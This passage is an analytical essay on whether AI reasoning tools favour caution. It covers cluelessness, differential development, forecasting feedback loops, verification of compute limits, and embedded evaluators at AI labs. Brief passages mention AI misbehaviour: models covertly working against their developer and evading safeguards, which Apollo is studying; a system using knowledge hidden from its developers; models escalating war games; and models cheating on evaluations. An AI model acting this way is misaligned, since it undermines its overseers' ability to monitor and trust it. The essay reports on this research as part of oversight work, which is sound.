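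The presumption still has some force, because people can invent a plausible backfire story about almost anything. Suppose 10% of improvements in public information do more harm than good, and people can tell a plausible backfire story about 80% of the harmful ones and 40% of the others. Hearing such a story should then raise the estimated chance of harm only from 10% to about 18%. The harm would then have to be at least 4.5 times as large as the benefit to justify giving up the improvement. Specific evidence, such as signs that two hostile governments are almost evenly matched, should shift the estimate further than a story that would fit any forecast.

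### Simple and complex cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can weigh such consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless version of this problem from a more serious one.

In Greaves's example of simple cluelessness, you help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children some of them conceive. Those children's lives then affect the world for centuries. The effects don't fade, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, the net result of 100 effects of equal size will typically be about 10 times as large as one effect, and the net result of 10,000 will be about 100 times as large.

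But you have no more reason to think that helping her will lead to a future dictator than to think that walking past will. Greaves argues that you should give the two possibilities equal probability. The unforeseeable effects then cancel out in expectation, so you can decide by the effects you can foresee.

Complex cluelessness arises when you have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, different reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, distributing bednets prevents children from dying of malaria. This also affects the size of the population, and there are serious but very different arguments that a larger population would be good or bad. Assigning equal probabilities to the two conclusions would be arbitrary, because the arguments for them don't mirror each other.

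A public AI forecaster might cause two strangers to meet and have a child who changes history, but so might its absence, which makes this a case of simple cluelessness. The forecaster might also start a race or prevent a fatal mistake, and because there is separate evidence for each possibility, weighing them involves complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

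Greaves suggests that someone in this position may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose publishing an evaluation would do 10 units of good but has a probability *p* of starting a race that does 40 units of harm. The expected value of publishing is then 10 − 40*p*. If the evidence fits any value of *p* from 10% to 40%, that value could be anywhere from +6 to −6, compared with 0 for staying silent.

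Greaves compares three rules for such cases, none of which favours silence over publishing in this example. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both publishing and silence. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so it forbids both. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. Greaves considers this the most promising account of why these decisions feel so uncomfortable.

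Greaves also points out that ordinary decisions have the same structure. A government can't foresee all the effects of raising taxes to pay for schools, and a couple can't foresee all the effects of having a child. Most people accept that they must use judgement in such cases, and Greaves regards constant paralysis as closer to an illness than to wisdom. This comparison may be too reassuring for decisions about AI, where a mistake could be permanent, but higher stakes don't make inaction easier to justify.

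Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) is more sceptical. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he argues that people can't even conceive of many of the futures that matter, so someone who cares impartially about everyone can't justifiably rank one strategy above another. In a later summary, also called *Cluelessness*, he says that what people do can still matter, because they also have other values. For instance, an evaluator might publish a warning simply because hiding it would be dishonest.

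His critics answered in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant found the idea that nobody could know whether learning more was worthwhile especially absurd, but admitted that learning has costs and that new evidence can widen a range of estimates. Another compared donating a tenth of one's income to people in extreme poverty with taking a nice vacation, and said that no plausible set of probabilities made the comparison unclear. Someone else replied that the donation might increase the suffering of farmed animals or slightly speed up dangerous technology.

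DiGiovanni was not persuaded. Another participant asked whether he had ever done anything, even thinking a little more about backfires, that he should have expected to be better than the alternative in this impartial sense. He said he didn't think so, because unintended effects on a cosmic scale would be much larger than the intended ones. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, an essay from the same competition, argues that people should start with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of trying to estimate the welfare of the whole world.

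DiGiovanni's argument gives no special support to people who fear backfires. Someone who opposes a forecaster because it might start a race is claiming to know something about its consequences, so they can't consistently dismiss its benefits as unknowable.

### Inaction, research or hedging?

If a group abandons a reasoning tool, AI companies and traders will keep building forecasters, perhaps with less concern about side effects, so abandoning it doesn't return the world to a neutral state. Doing nothing is sometimes the best option, but uncertainty about whether a tool would help or harm isn't enough to show that it is.

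Uncertainty is a better reason for research. Suppose, in the evaluation example, that *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. If the evaluator has to decide now, publishing is worth 0 on average. If the evaluator could first learn from a study which figure is right, they would publish only at 10%, when publishing is worth 6, so the average would rise to 3. The study is worth doing if its expense and delay together reduce the value by less than 3 units. The briefing experiment proposed earlier might provide some of the missing evidence, though it would not predict officials' behaviour perfectly.

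Hedging can work even if the research fails. Suppose the evaluator can persuade the two governments to set up a direct channel for discussing the results, which takes 1 unit off the value of publishing but halves the harm from a race. Publishing with the channel is then worth 9 − 20*p*, or between +1 and +7 over the same range. So even without knowing *p*, the evaluator knows that publishing with the channel is better than silence.

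If the channel had a drawback worth 3 units, publishing with it would be worth between −1 and +5, so the evaluator could no longer be sure that it was better than silence. At 40%, publishing would be worth −1 with the channel and −6 without it. At 10%, it would be worth +5 with the channel and +6 without it. Whether to include the channel would depend on how likely the evaluator thought the higher probability was.

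DiGiovanni could object that a direct channel between governments would have unforeseen effects, but so would every alternative, including silence. A more practical problem is that each hedge protects against only some kinds of backfire. The channel might limit a race, but it would not correct a mistake that both governments' AI advisers share.

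## How to tell which reasoning tools favour caution

A funder may be able to tell which of two reasoning tools is safer to build without knowing whether better reasoning in general would make the AI transition safer. For example, the funder might have to choose between a system that tracks a rival country's data centres and one that collects reports of AI accidents. Both would leave people better informed, but the first would mostly show governments who is ahead.

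### Developing the safer technology first

Differential development means advancing protective or clarifying technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He thought nobody could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but people could influence which technologies came first, for example by developing vaccines before anyone could engineer new diseases. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technology to knowledge in general, calling it "differential intellectual progress". In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a concern about power, favouring defensive technologies that don't require people to trust a central authority. His examples include prediction markets and Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add corrections to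 misleading posts.

Probably no one can steer technology this precisely. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, because it could help with other dangers, but it is now the technology many worried people most want to delay. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how Soviet censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

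Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, yet Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues suggest in *Differential technology development* that the approach may be particularly promising for AI. Both views can be right if people choose between particular uses of AI. Nobody can predict everything a better language model will do, but a tool for tracing quotations will fairly clearly help journalists more than weapon designers.

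The objection Buterin found most compelling was that if superintelligence is only about six years away, speeding up good technologies won't be enough, and governments will also have to slow down dangerous ones. He would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Reasoning tools can't replace such measures, though they might help governments decide when to use them.

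### What Finnveden wants AI to be better at

Finnveden's essay for Forethought describes three ways AI's abilities could be well or badly balanced. He wants AI to be much better at persuading people of true things than at persuading them of anything, true or not. He cites a test called "web of lies", in which 2024 models seemed significantly better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods.

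He also wants AI to be good at work that helps us understand the world, such as forecasting, policy development and philosophy, relative to work that builds new technologies, such as programming, AI research and biotechnology. He suspects this balance is good but isn't confident. He reasons that new technologies could cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and that better understanding could help prevent this.

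His last concern is who can use an AI system's knowledge. Suppose a company trains a system to predict share prices. The system might develop powerful ways of analysing the world, but its developers would see only its predictions. If it had goals of its own, it might use knowledge that the developers couldn't access. Even if it had no such goals, people might be able to use its full abilities only for tasks with easily measured results. For example, they could tell whether it had built a powerful machine, but not whether it had correctly forecast that releasing the machine would cause a catastrophe.

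Finnveden gives four reasons to think that developers could speed up understanding without speeding up building as much. Builders usually get clearer feedback on whether something works, can make more use of precise mathematical models, and work on more self-contained problems. Someone trying to understand a war or an election has to combine messy evidence from many fields and also correct for political bias. He admits that each of these differences has exceptions, but methods that cope with poor feedback and political bias should help understanding more than building.

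He thinks all three balances could improve with research on scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For instance, an AI could break its argument into steps that people can spot-check. People could then believe well-supported claims and doubt the rest. Developers could draw out more of what a system knows, with the biggest gains in subjects with poor feedback. Practice at forecasting and strategic analysis should also favour understanding, but will favour truth only if developers reward accuracy instead of persuasiveness.

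Finnveden's main worry is that general progress will make this work obsolete. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. A team might spend a year writing forecasting rules for one model and then find that the next model does better without them. AI companies will also spend far more than any charity on agents and artificial training data. Finnveden therefore prefers projects that become more useful as computing power grows, such as having AI systems write and resolve huge numbers of forecasting questions. Working on even short-lived improvements might train people to improve later models faster, or the improvements might show governments what is coming.

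### Five tests

Sandberg points out that a protective project needs only one willing funder, even if everyone else mistakenly rejects it. But a harmful project also needs only one. If each of ten funders has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. Before funding a project, funders could all ask five questions based on the ways better reasoning can backfire.

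1. *Does the tool correct beliefs about risk, or only about value and position?* In the earlier game, two states that learned only how valuable AI was started to race, while two that first learned how dangerous it was did not. A builder could list the questions that users are most likely to ask and count how many concern what might go wrong.

2. *Does it help understanding more than building?* If a laboratory's research department would be the keenest customer, the tool will probably speed up AI development. It needn't have no effect on building at all. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes speeding up helpful AI capabilities in particular, and Forethought thinks that this could be worth a small increase in the risk from dangerous ones.

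3. *Does it work better for true claims than for false ones?* Suppose one tool moves readers 20 points towards a true claim or 18 points towards a false one, while another moves them 12 points or 2. If half the users are defending falsehoods, the first tool moves readers towards the truth by only 1 point on average, and the second by 5. The more powerful tool is better only if more than two-thirds of its users are defending truths.

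4. *Can many actors use it?* As in the example of the postponed election, a tool that only the government has is more dangerous than one that its critics have too.

5. *Does it preserve independent sources?* A tool that shows people the evidence is less likely to start a cascade than one that only gives an answer, especially if everyone uses the same tool.

The answers shouldn't simply be added up. If two hostile states are almost level, a tool's effect on beliefs about risk may matter most. For an adviser that every hospital uses, independence probably matters most.

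### Applying the tests

An AI forecaster would turn a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones and estimate a probability for each. In a 2024 trial with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people advised by a language model made forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than people given a weaker model that gave no numbers. But an adviser instructed to be overconfident and ignore past frequencies also improved people's forecasts. People may therefore struggle to tell good advice from bad, even when both are useful.

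A scenario-planning tool would have AI systems play the main actors in a situation while another acts as game master and judges what happens. It would run the scenario hundreds of times and report what made the outcomes differ. Forethought warns that a bias in the game master would distort the rest of the scenario, and that nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 before 2030. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts, and the models tended to start arms races. Those models are now old, but a planning tool with the same fault would make it look to ministers as if their rivals were bound to race.

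Automated open-source intelligence would let people select any reported action and see the likely motives behind it, inferred from public records. In 2021 human analysts in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. The American military, which already knew about China's build-up, cited such discoveries as confirmation of a growing threat. Forethought adds that it is easy to generate plausible theories about people's motives and sometimes impossible to tell from public information which is right.

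Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from and how well supported it is. Huang and colleagues found that AI models can learn to use this information. People may find it harder, though. In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people images and videos with details of their origin. The details made people more suspicious of deceptive material, but incomplete details also made them doubt honest material.

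Reliability tracking would show how often someone's past statements on a topic turned out to be true. In 2012, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler wrote to some American state legislators to remind them that fact-checkers were watching. Critics later questioned the accuracy of fewer of these legislators than of those who got no letter, though this was rare in either group. Readers may respond less to reliability tracking than politicians do. In a 2022 study, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that reliability ratings beside news links didn't improve the average person's choice of news or reduce their false beliefs. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit, so that a flawed tracker doesn't win lasting trust.

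Under incident reporting, AI developers would tell a shared body about accidents and near misses. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The United States set up a confidential reporting system for all airlines in 1976. Flying has since become much safer, though better aircraft and training also contributed. Airlines had good reason to share, because a crash makes passengers afraid of every airline, but an AI company might fear that its report would help a competitor or be used against it in a lawsuit.

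Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do things such as hack a power grid or help someone make a biological weapon. The delays to Mythos and Astra suggest that companies will act on the results.

Researchers have tested debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the systems could read a story that the judges couldn't see. Human judges picked the right answer about 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Google DeepMind researchers later used AI judges and got mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no private information. The forum post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* notes the objection that the problems holding back alignment also hold back capabilities. A developer that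 can judge difficult work more accurately can also train a more capable model.

The answers in the table are judgements about each design, and a different version of the same tool could do better or worse.

| Tool | Corrects beliefs about risk? | Helps understanding more than building? | Works better for true claims? | Can many use it? | Preserves independent sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting | Depends on the questions | Mostly, unless it predicts AI experiments | Yes, if outcomes are soon known | Yes | No, if everyone uses the same few |
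| Scenario planning | Possibly, but may exaggerate conflict | Yes | Unclear | Yes, but richer users can run more | No, if one game master is standard |
| Automated open-source intelligence | Rarely; mostly position | Yes | Only partly | Yes, for public information | Partly |
| Provenance tracing | Only if people trace claims about risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability tracking | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes, if the ratings are sound | Yes | Partly; people may all follow the top-rated source |
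| Incident reporting | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if someone checks the reports | Yes, if developers share them | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes, but also value and position | Mixed; developers may use the tests as targets | Yes, if models can't cheat | The results, but not every method | Only with several evaluators |
| Scalable oversight | Yes, if it exposes faults | Mixed | Yes, in some trials | Mainly developers at first | No, if the overseers share errors |

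Incident reporting and provenance tracing favour caution the most. They aren't necessarily the most valuable tools, because an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong, and tracing a claim to its source won't reveal a danger nobody has noticed. Evaluations and scalable oversight favour caution less, but they could detect a dangerous system before anyone releases it.

If a tool doesn't seem to favour caution, that can also be a reason to change its design. The builders of a tool for gathering intelligence on rivals could have it track their accidents and safety tests as well as their data centres. An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability in a model could report at the same time whether the developer's safeguards stopped the model from using it.

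### Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in four years could make people more careful or less. A regulator that needs three years to write safety rules might wait if superintelligence seemed ten years away, but would start at once if it seemed four years away. A rival government might treat the same forecast as a deadline for catching up or, in Bas and Coe's model, as a reason to attack.

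The forecast can also change the date, because the investors and officials who read it help decide how fast AI advances. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within three years would be 30% without a forecast, and every 10 points of announced probability attract enough investment to add 5 points to the true chance. If the forecaster announces *q*%, the true chance becomes (30 + *q*/2)%. The only accurate forecast is then 60%, twice what the chance would have been without it.

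Suppose instead that the chance would be 60% without a forecast, and that announcements alarm governments into slowing down, so the true chance is 60 − *q*/2. The accurate forecast is then 40%. The forecaster would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so its record wouldn't show whether it had doubled the chance of superintelligence or cut it by a third.

Two different forecasts of the same event can both be accurate if the forecast affects the outcome. If investors ignore forecasts below 50% but spend heavily in response to higher ones, the true chance might be 20% after a low forecast and 80% after a high one, so a forecaster could honestly announce either number. Forethought thinks that people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before such effects became serious, which leaves time to work out how to handle them. There may be less time for forecasts of AI timelines than for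 most others, because a few large investors and governments can change the outcome.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to check. Finnveden suggests training models only on data from before a certain date, perhaps 3 or 30 years ago, and testing them on what happened next. He also suggests a test using questions that resolve within a year, in which one team makes an AI adviser as accurate as possible and another makes one that is subtly misleading. If people can't spot the misleading advice, they shouldn't trust AI advice about the more distant future.

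Keeping timeline forecasts secret would leave the public relying on dates from AI companies, some of which are trying to raise money. An independent forecaster could make publishing less dangerous by forecasting two dates together. For example, it might expect AI systems to run their own research by 2028, but expect evaluators to be able to check such systems reliably only by 2031. Readers who saw only the first date might conclude that a valuable technology is close, without seeing that the three-year gap suggests whoever builds it first may be unable to control it. The second date would be very uncertain, but giving a wide range would still be more useful than leaving it out. The forecaster could also leave out which country is likely to build such systems first, since publishing that could make war more likely and regulators don't need it to write safety rules.

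### Forecasts of what a policy would do

A forecast conditional on a policy estimates what would happen if a government adopted it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of this kind can mislead a cautious government. Suppose Congress is considering a rule that would halve the chance of a serious AI accident. There is a 30% chance that AI systems are in an alarming state, in which the chance of an accident is 40% without the rule and 20% with it. Otherwise the chance is 5% without the rule and 2.5% with it. Congress will find out whether the systems are in this state before it votes, and will pass the rule 80% of the time if they are and 10% of the time if they aren't.

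Congress would then pass the rule mostly when AI was already dangerous. The chance of an accident is about 16% given that the rule passes and about 8% given that it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who compared them would conclude that the rule doubles the risk.

One solution is to forecast separately for alarming and less alarming systems, which would show that the rule halves the risk in both cases. This works only if the forecaster knows what Congress will respond to. Another solution is to make some decisions at random. If a lottery decided whether to adopt the rule, the accurate forecasts would be 7.75% with it and 15.5% without it. No legislature would choose a national safety law by lottery, but a regulator could randomly choose which models get an extra month of testing, and forecasters could learn from the results.

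Forecasters also see only what happens under the policy the government chose, so they can never score their forecast for the alternative. A government should therefore give these forecasts less weight than the forecaster's general record would suggest.

The condition a forecast assumes can matter as much as the forecast's accuracy. In the earlier game, even a state that understood the risk could do better by racing than by stopping alone. A minister who asked what would happen if only their own country stopped would therefore get a correct forecast that favoured racing. Asking what would happen if both countries stopped would produce a forecast that favoured stopping. Provided each government could check that the other had really stopped, a tool that suggested asking about both countries whenever someone asked about one would do more for caution than a tool that answered the original question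 more precisely.

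## How verification tools change the effect of shared knowledge

Two governments can both understand that a race would probably end badly and race anyway, because neither trusts the other to hold back. In the earlier game about value and risk, with a prize of 100 and the true risks known, each state gets 50 if both hold back, 25 if it races alone, −50 if it alone holds back, and −37.5 if both race. If *q* is the chance that a state gives to its rival holding back, its choices are worth:

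- Holding back: 50*q* − 50(1 − *q*) = 100*q* − 50
- Racing: 25*q* − 37.5(1 − *q*) = 62.5*q* − 37.5

Holding back is better if 37.5*q* > 12.5, which means *q*, the chance that the rival holds back, must be above one-third. A state will race if it puts that chance at 30%, but not if it puts it at 40%.

The amount of trust needed depends on how dangerous the states think AI is.

| Chance of disaster if one state races | Chance if both race | Trust needed to hold back |
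|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 35% | 45% | 12% |

Learning about the danger therefore helps, but some trust is still necessary. Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping to a stated limit, can supply that trust. Suppose a state believes there is only a 20% chance that its rival is holding back. It then carries out an inspection that would catch a racing rival 80% of the time and would never wrongly flag one that is holding back. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance rises to 56%. If the inspection would catch a racing rival only half the time, finding nothing would raise the chance to exactly the one-third threshold.

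Each state has to be able to check on the other. If a spy satellite shows one state that its rival's data centres are idle, the rival learns nothing about the first state. It may still expect a race and start one, and the first state knows this.

Verification can also deter cheating. In the earlier case with a prize of 200, a state gets 100 by racing alone but only 50 by keeping a promise to hold back, so the promise isn't credible. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the rival to join the race, and each state gets −5 when both race. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − *d*) − 5*d* on average, which is less than 50 if *d* is above about 48%.

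### Checking a limit on AI training

Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of computation. Checking this would take five steps:

1. *Declaration.* Each state lists its large data centres and the chips in them, and the other compares the list with satellite images, chip sales and electricity use. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would need only 1.4 megawatts apiece and might pass for ordinary computer centres.
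2. *Monitoring of chips and power.* A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly. Sensors can record the power they use, and devices on the network cables can record the traffic between them.
3. *Checks on what the chips ran.* The operator saves regular snapshots of its work. Inspectors choose some stretches at random, run them again on a computer both sides trust, and compare the results. If 5% of the stretches are fake, checking 60 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Honest results can also differ slightly, because different chips round numbers differently.
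4. *Inspection.* Visitors count the chips, look for tampering with the sensors and interview staff. Employees can also report violations in confidence.
5. *Response.* Suppose a secret training run would give a state an unbeatable lead after six months. If the other state takes two months to detect it, three to establish that it broke the agreement and two to restart its own training, the response comes a month too late.

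Two technical reviews from mid-2025 judged that much of the verification technology was not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes layers of checks that could eventually back one another up: security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. But some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also found many of the best technical methods out of reach, but pointed out that states can often make up for this by giving inspectors more access.

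Declarations and visits could start soonest, since they need little new technology. Power sensors and network devices use familiar parts, but a government that controls the building would have plenty of time to tamper with them. Trustworthy records from inside the chips may have to wait for new chips. How governments respond to a detected violation depends more on politics than engineering, and even a perfect sensor would be of little use if they hadn't agreed beforehand what to do.

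### What inspectors learn by accident

Access for inspectors is what states are most reluctant to give. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this reluctance is the main reason arms control is uncommon. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but inspectors who can see whether a base holds banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state may build arms in secret while the other watches. A deal without inspections can deter cheating only if:

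δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it if it hasn't succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. *G* is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who gets caught, *k* is the cost of the programme, and δ is the value of the next period relative to this one. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

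Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 10%, *S* is 40, *G* is 200 and *k* is 1. The chance of detection, τ, then has to be at least 41%. If spies and satellites provide only 20%, the states need inspectors. Inspectors who raise it to 60% can deter cheating, provided the inspected state gets at least 29.5 of the 40 units saved. That leaves at most 10.5 for the state that sends them. If the inspectors learn enough to raise the value of an attack to their own government by 10.5 units, that government will attack, so the other state won't let them in.

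Iraq fits this pattern. According to Coe and Vaynman, after the 1991 Gulf War it blocked the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. These three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though other rivalries may have failed to produce agreements for different reasons.

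The problem could be worse for AI. Unlike an inspector who has only seen a missile, one who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Records that prove how long a training run lasted may also reveal how to train models better. States also want to limit military competition without giving up a technology's civilian uses, a difficulty Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to plan attacks, so inspectors might have to look through a lot of innocent commercial work.

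Monitoring can also backfire by revealing where rivals stand relative to each other. A meter that reported exactly how much computation each state had used would help show that neither was cheating. But it might also show that they were nearly tied or that one was about to finish a decisive system, and in the earlier models, that knowledge can lead rivals to cut corners or attack.

### Showing compliance and little else

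A verification tool can protect secrets by collecting detailed evidence but releasing only a short answer. For example, a sealed meter could report whether a training run had passed a limit agreed by two governments, without revealing whether the run had used 10% or 90% of that limit. Each government would have more reason to trust the other, and neither would learn much about who was ahead.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a more flexible tool, an AI auditor. Two organisations agree on a list of questions, and the auditor studies all of one organisation's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It reports its answers to both organisations, along with how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. Afterwards the auditor's servers delete the data. A more advanced version would also give both sides reasons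 to trust the hardware, so they wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the auditor.

The answers could still give away too much. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one number from 1,024, so a government that could keep asking about different limits would soon know its rival's computing power quite precisely. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

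False alarms are another problem, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. If an auditor that reports every month wrongly accuses an honest state 1% of the time, there is a 45% chance of at least one false accusation in five years. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm probably wouldn't last, so the states would need a second check before responding. That check should be independent, because a copy of the same AI model might repeat the mistake.

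A dishonest state could also show the auditor forged records. Forethought suggests building prototype auditors that try to detect whether their environment is real or counterfeit, and measuring how often they succeed. It also suggests studying whether two parties could prove what code is running on a computer in the room with them. It thinks a really useful auditor would be technically hard to build because it would have to be extremely reliable, and it offers legal, financial and supply-chain audits as possible early uses. Those would give developers practice, but a company that wants to pass a financial audit is a much weaker opponent than a government hiding a military project.

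### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have started on a less ambitious kind of checking, done by people. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access much like an employee's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei's proposal would let evaluators see the companies' offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

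Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitoring a model in only some of the places where the company uses it.

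OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says seems a lot like contract work. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

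The evaluators get less access than an OpenAI employee. OpenAI says it will share some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unreleased models. But none of the evaluators can read its internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for this work yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. It conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

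A clean report is less informative when evaluators have restricted access. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has a serious hidden problem. If evaluators with full access would find it 80% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 5%. If evaluators with restricted access would find it only 30% of the time, a clean report lowers it to about 15%. Readers who didn't know about the restrictions would greatly underestimate the risk.

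Evaluators' freedom to publish is also in dispute. Both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wouldn't require approval of the full text, and would let evaluators reveal whether it had made major redactions.

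Apollo's terms show how this might work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers can then be suspicious of what is missing.

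Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This arrangement seems to conflict with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

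Even independent evaluators need companies to invite them back. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit to OpenAI and grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators, and that this influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Employees may be cautious too. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

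So far the evaluators mostly study risk and don't check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but they could do both. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that it had delayed its next training run, but an evaluator with access to its schedules and computing records could tell rivals whether the run had started, without revealing anything about the model. OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its models over time, the measure its chief scientist had suggested for coordinating a slowdown, and an evaluator could check those figures too.

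Rival companies might believe an evaluator that OpenAI or Anthropic chose, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't. Amodei wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would make them less dependent on invitations but no more credible to Beijing. Their credibility there matters because an international agreement is probably necessary, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He reasons that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that rivals have to be open to a deal before enforcement matters.

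### Tools that help people make deals

The auditor is one of six tools that Forethought sketches to help groups cooperate. An AI facilitator would interview up to 300 people separately and propose decisions that most of them could accept. AI negotiators would bargain for each side through a neutral mediator that kept their secrets. Cheap AI arbitrators would settle disputes, and matchmaking systems would introduce people who might want to work together. Other AI systems would compare an institution's public statements with its internal records and alert an oversight body to contradictions.

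Forethought says verification tools could also help companies collude, small groups plot a coup, and criminals organise. The danger is greatest when the cooperation is confidential. For example, a price-fixing cartel often breaks down because its members secretly cut prices, and a confidential auditor could catch them. Forethought also worries that people may become more selfish if automated systems replace the social ties that now encourage good behaviour.

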